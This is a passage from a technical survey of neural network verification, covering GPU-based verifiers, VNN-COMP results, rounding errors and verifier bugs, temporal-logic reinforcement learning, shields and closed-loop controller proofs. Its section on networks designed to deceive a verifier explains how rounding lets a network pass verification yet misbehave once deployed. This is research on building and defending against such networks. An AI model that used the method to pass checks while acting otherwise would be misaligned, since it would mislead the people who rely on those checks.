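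This method replaces the linear programs with matrix multiplications, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Graphics processors multiply matrices quickly, and the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) says that one can handle tens of thousands of cases at once. On three sets of robustness questions, Wang and colleagues' verifier answered more than 90% within ten seconds and was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as verifiers that ran on ordinary processors. Some of that gain came from the hardware, but the older methods could not easily have used graphics processors, because a linear-programming solver works through a long series of steps that each depend on earlier ones.

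The resulting verifier, α,β-CROWN, also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible combinations that the straight lines allow. In the small network above, the second unit can be active only if the first one is, so a verifier can rule out cases where the second is active and the first is not. The developers of α,β-CROWN had added general cutting planes by the time of *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). In 2025 they added a method that discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this cut the running time by more than half on some questions about the stability of controllers.

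The problem is still NP-complete, but better bounds often settle a case while most of its units are still undecided.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Consider:

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

For every x, g(x) equals h(x). But interval bounds show without any splitting that g is at most 0.5, because the outer ReLU cannot be negative.

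Ordinary training does not favour g over h. Researchers can change this by computing bounds during training and penalising the network whenever the bounds fail to rule out a wrong label. Sven Gowal and colleagues studied this approach with interval bounds in 2018. It makes networks more robust and their robustness easier to prove.

Training networks this way lowers their accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this type. Four of them are below. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A distance of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to two steps.

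| Pictures and distance | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Protection against changes of two steps therefore lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and protection against eight steps lowers it by nearly 40. Even then, many of the pictures that the network labels correctly have no proof that changes of that size would leave the label the same.

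Slow verification also makes these networks hard to compare. The wide network has a lower proved score than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN left more than twice as many pictures undecided for the wide network. If both networks turned out to be robust on all their undecided pictures, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

### The competition and its rules

Researchers met at a symposium in 2019 and held the first International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2020, and it has taken place every year since. In 2021 the organisers introduced standard file formats for networks and specifications, which allowed them to run every tool on the same questions. α,β-CROWN had the highest total score that year, according to its award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021). It still relied partly on Gurobi, the commercial optimiser that had performed poorly on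 the ACAS Xu networks. Its developers explained in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) that they used Gurobi to tighten the limits on as many units as time allowed and α-CROWN for the rest.

A question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related questions form a benchmark, and anyone can propose one. Since 2024, benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants have gone into the regular track, and the rest have gone into the extended track.

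Under the 2025 rules, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it ran out of time. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raised its expected score only if it would be right more than 15 times out of 16. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a counterexample that worked. The organisers rented machines of equal cost for all the teams and no longer gave extra points for speed. They rescaled scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark with a dozen questions as much weight as one with a thousand.

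The 2025 competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Seven tools completed the evaluation, and α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 2,575 questions in the regular track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample.

The time limit for the ACAS Xu benchmark was 116 seconds per question, so that all 186 questions would fit into six hours. Some of the original Reluplex runs on this benchmark had taken days.

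### Results from Lisbon

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July, with 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. These are the leading tools of 2026 with their results from both years:

| Verifier | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Solved 2025 | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Solved 2026 |
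| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the totals do not measure progress from one year to the next. Many of these tools now use bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

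Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved nearly as many questions as a verifier that university teams had been developing for more than five years, although it built on their published methods.

ACAS Xu is a better measure of progress because its problems have stayed the same. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network on property 1 for the 41 networks it finished. PyRAT proved the property for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each, on much newer hardware.

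Finding a counterexample usually takes much simpler methods than proving that none exists, as a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple helps to show. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The gap in proofs is partly artificial, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that CROWN could solve on its own.

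### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about VGG-16. Some of these questions allow every pixel to change, but others allow only a single pixel to change. An image for this network consists of 150,528 numbers, and if nearly all of them are fixed, most units can vary only a little.

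Two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their creators kept them small because transformers are hard to verify, and both label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In these questions all 3,072 input values may change, by up to one step out of 255. The networks are around 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. (A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. The rules accept such a claim unless someone produces a counterexample, and the designers had already removed the questions for which they could find one.)

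Several other large networks in the competition have very few inputs. One benchmark uses networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Another uses networks with up to 68 million parameters to generate pictures of a road, but only five numbers vary in its verification questions. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input range directly without having to consider most combinations of units.

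Difficulty also depends on the size of the permitted change and on how the network computes its function. In a benchmark about indoor robots, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 questions about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes them harder to verify.

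A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters means little unless the reader knows which property was verified. The parameter count is less informative than how many inputs may vary, by how much, and how many units remain undecided as a result.

### What the properties require

About two thirds of the questions in the 2026 regular track concern local robustness or a similar property, for images, sentences or camera positions. Proving such a property does not show that the label was right.

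Other benchmarks come from engineering. One tests whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the lines and generators, and another whether predictions of an aircraft component's remaining life stay in a sensible range. A few concern control, including one that tests whether a small drone's controller always moves it towards a stable state. Its network has 275 parameters and includes a second network that approximates the drone's physics. How well a proof applies to a real drone therefore depends on how accurate that approximation is.

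Until 2026, the standard format for specifications also could not express a comparison between two networks, or between two runs of the same network, which a proof of robustness for all inputs needs. The organisers introduced a new format that allows such comparisons, and every benchmark in the regular track is now available in it.

The benchmark closest to what a user would want tests two chatbot classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. One is meant to recognise when a person is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly, and the other is meant to recognise medical questions. The designers reworded each question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside the box. Across both classifiers,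 it held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, though some of the failures may be at points that match no actual sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot's answer.

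## Rounding errors and bugs in neural network verifiers, 2020 to 2026

A verifier can report that a property is proved even though the network violates it when it runs. One cause is rounding. Most verifiers analyze a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds the result of every operation. The other cause is bugs in the verifiers, which are complicated programs, few of which have been proved correct.

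### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. In this format:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first sum, the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216 before it subtracts. A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor and software library. The same network can therefore give slightly different answers on two machines.

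Rounding can also break a property that is easy to prove for real numbers. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic SoftSign falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### Counterexamples to verified robustness

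Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verifier had wrongly certified as robust. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier that uses the Gurobi optimiser, and trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took an image that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened it as far as they could without reversing that verdict. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have reversed it, so some image within the permitted distance of the darkened one was very close to getting a different label. They used MIPVerify to find that image, then changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running network mislabelled it.

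They tried this with 32 images from each collection and five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations. Of those successes, 32 used a fast method of calculation with unusually large rounding errors.

CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against this attack. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened versions, all of which MIPVerify had accepted. An exact verifier lacks this protection because it accepts everything up to the point where the label changes.

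### Networks designed to deceive a verifier

An attacker who can also choose the network has a much easier task. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly verifies. Its first score comes from a ReLU unit whose input never rises above zero in real arithmetic, and its second score is fixed at 0.0000001, so CROWN proves that the second class always wins. When the network runs, rounding errors sometimes push the first score above the second, and Jia and Rinard found inputs that caused this in all five implementations.

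In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding errors to design networks whose actual robustness differs from what an exact verifier computes. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2⁵³ + t) − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 for every t from 0 to 1, so a harmful signal t that passes through this sum disappears from the verifier's calculation.

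More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem if the deployed network still rounds. Let s be the result of adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and let t be a signal between 0 and M that favours the wrong class. An attacker adds this term to the network:

ReLU(t − M·s)

In real arithmetic s is 1, so the term is always 0 and a verifier can correctly prove that it has no effect. On a machine that adds the numbers in the order given, s is 0 and the term equals t. The attacker can therefore supply a network that behaves well on the machine where the buyer tests it but badly on the machine where the buyer uses it.

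Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for ordinary networks and for maliciously built ones. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that is formally proved correct and calculates in exact fractions. It computes L, the most that the winning class's lead can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If the lead is greater than L·ε, every input within distance ε gets the same label in real arithmetic.

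For three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. He found none when he searched ordinary 8-bit images at the distances people normally use with these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. When he ran the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates at distances of 0.0004 to 0.009. The upper end of that range is larger than the smallest possible change to one pixel, about 0.004.

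He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes practically cancel out in real arithmetic. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, and rounding to that spacing loses detail that the subtraction cannot restore. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that got a different label. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

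These results suggest that rounding rarely matters for a 32-bit network that an engineer trained in good faith and that passes verification with some margin. It matters much more if the network comes from someone the user does not trust. Proof-carrying code works with untrusted suppliers because the host checks a proof about the code that will run, whereas most neural network verifiers check an idealised version of the network.

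### Bugs that other tools do not catch

A false proof is hard to notice if nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training networks to contain known counterexamples. For each of ten inputs per network, they chose a nearby point at random and trained the network to mislabel it, while also searching for other mislabelled points and training the network to label them correctly. These aims conflict, so they made the wrong class score only slightly higher than the right one at the chosen point and kept retraining on the attacks from the last 300 rounds. They then discarded every counterexample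 that strong attacks could find. One of these attacks used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each.

The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, each with 10 to 75 inputs. It also includes questions without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume that every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested claimed to have proved false properties:

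- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small blocks of values with their averages. On one network, α,β-CROWN's usual splitting method "proved" all nine false properties.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 properties of three networks, two of them vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi but did not know the exact cause. The 2024 version gave none, though it did not support transformers.

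PyRAT returned no false results. The pooling bug was in a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library was written as if pooling blocks never overlap or leave gaps, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. When two verifiers share code, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct.

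For ordinary networks, this type of bug is a bigger practical concern than rounding. It can make a verifier produce a wrong result even when the permitted changes are large, and adding a safety margin does not reliably prevent this.

### Disputed answers in the competition

The 2025 competition showed how rounding can complicate even the detection of errors. Some counterexamples violated a property on the hardware where a tool found them but not on the organisers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. The first time, they required an exact violation, and the second time they accepted anything within one millionth:

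| Verifier | Incorrect results, exact rule | Incorrect results, tolerance of one millionth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples many inputs, improves the most extreme ones and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The tolerance also moved NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

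The larger counts do not necessarily mean more errors. If a network's output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999995, a proof of the property is correct. But under the tolerance, the input that produces this maximum counts as a counterexample, so the tool that proved the property loses points.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it with fixed software. If it misses an output condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but other tools are not penalised for claiming a proof. This removes most of the unfairness, though a result very close to the limit may still depend on the software.

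Under the new rule, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and Agate, an unfinished verifier by a single developer, had 955. The organisers recorded none for PyRAT or Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code. These counts include only errors that someone exposed, so the real numbers may be higher. The competition now has some questions with known answers, including networks built from logical formulas and a set in the style of SoundnessBench.

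### Allowing for rounding

The simplest precaution is to prove a stronger property than necessary, such as robustness at 0.1 when 0.09999 would be enough. Jia and Rinard warned that this gives no guarantee, because nothing limits how large the rounding errors can be in a badly behaved or malicious network.

Outward rounding does provide a limit, because the verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. For the sum (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216, the addition gives a range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, the nearest 32-bit floating-point numbers on either side of the exact sum. Subtraction then gives a range from 0 to 2, which includes both answers a computer might give. A verifier using this range could not prove that the attacker's term ReLU(t − M·s) is always zero.

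The verifier has to compute ranges that cover rounding in both the deployed network and its own calculations, and these ranges widen with every operation. Murray tested GPUPoly, an existing verifier that uses this approach, and found that in 32-bit arithmetic it certified almost nothing on four of five networks.

Murray's own certifier keeps the constant L and separately calculates the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere within the permitted distance. It rejected all the false certificates he had found. For the digit classifier, the share of test images certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although an additional 64-bit run of each image raised it to 32.95%. Another network with the same design but a different task lost only about one percentage point, so network size was not the main reason for the CIFAR-10 drop. In 16-bit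 arithmetic, the method certified nothing.

He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself. The certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python, has not been formally verified, so the results still depend on that code being correct.

Calculating with exact fractions avoids rounding in the verifier, but it is slow. For one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the exact calculation took tens of hours, while Murray's version, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding errors, took seconds. Exact calculation also does not account for rounding in the network itself.

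Another option is to change the network so that its values are always multiples of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the computer can remove the error by rounding each result to the correct multiple. Verification can then be both sound and complete for the network that actually runs. Jia and Rinard proposed this but noted that researchers had studied the training of such networks much less.

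### Certificates and verified code

Bugs in a verifier matter less if it produces a certificate that a small program can check. For the earlier proof that h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6, the certificate would list the two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and the inequalities used in each.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network, and that the arithmetic is correct. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases. Such a checker would have rejected the false proofs about average pooling, provided its own description of pooling was correct.

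In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that it works only with a particular verifier. The certificate also has to account for every case, and a difficult property may need a very large number of them. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate about real numbers would still not cover rounding in the deployed network.

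The most direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tools often did not fully support functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but supplying the code for these functions made little difference.

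## Temporal logic, shields and learned controllers, 2014 to 2026

The neural network proofs described so far concern single outputs. A controller produces outputs continually, and each one affects its next input. Kaulen and colleagues call verifying a network alone open-loop verification, and verifying it together with the system it controls closed-loop verification. A closed-loop specification has to describe a sequence of events.

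### Requirements about sequences

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from 1977, builds such specifications from facts about single moments. G p means that p is always true, F p that p is eventually true, and p U q that p stays true until q becomes true. Here are two requirements for a delivery robot, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

- Never enter the stairwell, and keep returning to the charger: G ¬stairs ∧ G F charger
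- Stay out of the laboratory until the light turns green: ¬lab U green

G F charger means that at every moment the robot has another visit to the charger ahead of it. F G charger means that the robot eventually reaches the charger and stays there forever. The second formula, which uses U, is stricter than the English sentence because it also requires the light to turn green eventually. If the light never turns green, the robot violates the formula no matter what it does.

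### From a formula to a reward

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state according to what is true at each step. The automaton for ¬lab U green has three states. It begins in "waiting" and moves permanently either to "satisfied" when the light turns green or to "failed" if the robot enters the laboratory first.

The stairwell formula requires the robot to keep returning to the charger forever, so no finite part of a run is enough to satisfy it. Its automaton accepts a run that visits "at charger" infinitely often and never enters "failed". *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) used Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only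 finitely often and the second infinitely often.

The next step combines the automaton with a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. Each state of the combined model is a pair, such as "robot in the corridor, automaton waiting". A building with 100 locations and an automaton with three states give at most 300 pairs. The robot may enter the laboratory only after the light has turned green, and the automaton's state serves as the robot's memory of whether this has happened. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) explains that maximising the probability of satisfying the formula then means maximising the probability of reaching a particular set of pairs.

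A learning agent also needs a reward. For the laboratory formula, the designer can give one point when the automaton enters "satisfied" and nothing otherwise, so the expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Rewards are harder to design for formulas that require endless repetition. A robot that must keep visiting two rooms, and earns a point for every visit to either, can collect points forever in one room. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) avoids this by rewarding only the visits still due. Its method also computes the automaton's state as the agent moves, so the program never has to store the whole combined model.

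Most learning algorithms discount later rewards, which can change which policy is best. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. A five-step route that succeeds 90% of the time is then worth about 0.86, while a 50-step route that always succeeds is worth only 0.61. The agent would choose the short route, although the long one is more likely to satisfy the formula. A smaller discount fixes this example, but how small it must be depends on the environment.

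### What no learner can guarantee

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin asked which formulas an agent can reliably learn to satisfy in an unknown environment. They required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples could depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that an algorithm can guarantee this for every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

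Their explanation uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in state g and can press one of two buttons. One button leads to the goal h with probability p, the other leads to a trap q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays at g. The environments differ only in which button is which. The agent has to satisfy F h, meaning it must eventually reach h. Pressing the right button repeatedly reaches h with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one repeatedly never does.

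Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no evidence about which button is right. The probability that it stays at g through all N trials is at least (1 − p)^N, and in that case no algorithm can do better than a coin flip in both environments. Its probability of failure is therefore at least half of (1 − p)^N in one of them. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives:

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

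For δ = 10%, the agent needs at least about 1,600 trials if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent isn't given p, so it has no way to tell when it has run enough trials. The formula G ¬q, "never enter the trap", has the same problem. When the researchers ran existing algorithms on this example, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

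A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has 100 steps and p is one in a million, the right button succeeds only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the agent's chance of success.

This theorem rules out the guarantee that the 2015 research priorities called for learning agents to have, when the criterion has no time limit and the agent may face any environment. But engineers usually know something about the environment. If they know that p is at least one in a thousand, pressing one button 4,600 times gives a 99% chance of finding out where it leads. Algorithms that use a known minimum probability provide guarantees. Others return a policy with the best error bound they can establish, which may be as wide as 0% to 100%.

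### Shields

Designers who know which events are dangerous can prevent them without relying on the agent to learn to avoid them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues placed a shield between a learning agent and its environment. The shield blocks any action that could make a violation of the safety specification unavoidable. Designers compute the shield in advance from that specification and an abstract model of the environment. The model has to include everything the environment might do but can omit details that don't affect safety.

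The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a drone example, simplified here. At each step the drone flies one cell north or east, but the wind may carry it one cell north-east instead. Columns run east from 1 to 5, and rows run north from A to D and beyond. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and everything north of it is open.

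| Cell | Flying north may lead to | Flying east may lead to | Permitted actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4A | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B | None is safe |
| 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B or 5C | None is safe |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | None is safe |
| 4C | 4D or 5D | 5C or 5D | North |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | North |
| 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | North |
| 3C | 3D or 4D | 4C or 4D | North and east |

The algorithm works backwards from the building. In the first round it marks 4A and 4B as dangerous, because from there either action may end in a crash. In the second round it marks 3A, because either action may lead to 4B. The third round marks no new cells, so all the other free cells form the winning region. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the drone in this region. At 2A, for example, it stops the drone from flying east, although the building is three columns away.

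Alshiekh and colleagues also computed a shield for a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and each setting of the valve must last at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres might flow in before the agent could close it. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states.

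In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one, which took two seconds to compute, it never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield kept the agent from running out of oxygen and did not change its score. An agent may still need the shield after training, because if it receives the reward for the safe action that replaced its own choice, training does not discourage it from choosing unsafe actions.

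Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. They made the agents safer with a shield that runs the game's emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead. The emulator is an exact model of the game, and no comparable model exists for street traffic.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee fails. Suppose the shield permits a drone to fly east from 3C, and a gust carries it two cells instead of one, into the building at 5C. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, which then permits every action. Designers can add a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region. They can also include stronger gusts in the model, but the shield will then block more actions.

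### Limits on risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A sensor may fail at any moment, and a shield that treats every possible failure as certain would block everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore used shields based on probabilities, which block an action if it is too much riskier than the safest alternative.

These shields can let an agent exceed an overall limit on risk, because small risks add up. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the risk of an accident within four steps must not exceed 10%, and an agent can take a certain risky action once without breaking this limit. A shield that only checks whether the agent could still stay within the limit from now on will permit the action at every step. The article still prefers this kind of shield, because the alternative is hard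 to compute and restricts an agent for past risks that caused no harm.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that no shield can guarantee a limit on overall risk and also permit every policy that stays within it. Suppose a drone has an equal chance of being sent along a left or a right route. Each route has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the overall risk of a crash is 50%. A policy that takes only the left shortcut or only the right one stays within the limit, but a policy that takes both always crashes. On the left route, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done on the right. If it permits both of the policies that take a single shortcut, it also permits the one that takes both shortcuts, so it has to forbid at least one acceptable policy to guarantee the limit.

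The proposed solution is a shield that guarantees that the risk stays within the limit and permits more policies as it processes more records of past behaviour, though it can need very many records. The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the model. If a sensor fails ten times as often as the designers assumed, the real risk may be far above the limit.

### Neural controllers in closed loop

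Closed-loop verification tries to prove that a particular trained controller is safe, whereas a shield leaves the agent's policy unexamined. The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the neural network could give from them. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the machine could reach before the next command, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe from those starting states for the steps analyzed.

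Small errors in the computed bounds make verification difficult because they grow at each step. For example, a controller might move a position x halfway to zero at each step by adding the correction u = −0.5x. If x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the next position is between 0.45 and 0.55. But adding the separate bounds for x and u, without using the link between them, gives a range from 0.35 to 0.65. After ten steps, the real range has halved each time and is about 0.0002 wide, while the computed range has grown by half each time and is more than 11 wide. Modern tools avoid much of this growth by recording how u depends on x.

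Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results of an annual competition for such tools. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The systems have between two and 12 state dimensions, meaning numbers such as position, speed and angle that describe the machine at a given moment. Half of them have four. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons, and the properties cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds of motion. These are some of the results:

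| Benchmark | State dimensions | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a safe distance from a car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, each in less than four seconds |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Keeping an aeroplane within limits | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found violations |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller range of starting states |
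| Limiting a spacecraft's speed while docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled it for the full range of starting states |

The benchmarks and overall results were almost the same as in 2025, though one tool had become much faster. The spacecraft looked safe in simulations, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to be useful. In a navigation task, CORA took almost seven minutes to verify a controller with ordinary training and about two seconds to verify one trained to be robust.

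Two of the benchmarks show how much a result can depend on the model of the system. One is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system passes if the pilot always chooses the middle of the recommended accelerations but fails if the pilot chooses the worst of them. The other is a pendulum controller. Three tools modeled it as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modeled it as updating continuously and found a violation. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this disagreement. Both answers can be correct, but an engineer has to know which model fits the real controller.

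### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability analysis usually covers only a fixed period. A barrier function can prove that a system stays safe for all time by assigning each state a number. The number must be zero or less in every starting state and more than zero in every unsafe state, and no step may take it from zero or less to more than zero. For the controller that halves x, suppose any position beyond 2 is unsafe. The function |x| − 1.1 meets all three conditions, so the machine never reaches an unsafe position. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls as the system moves. For the same controller, x² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its value.

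These proofs are short once someone has found the right function. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the function, and an open-loop verifier then checks the conditions over a whole region. Barrier functions can also work as shields. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes a method that uses them to detect a learner's unsafe actions and guide it towards safe ones.

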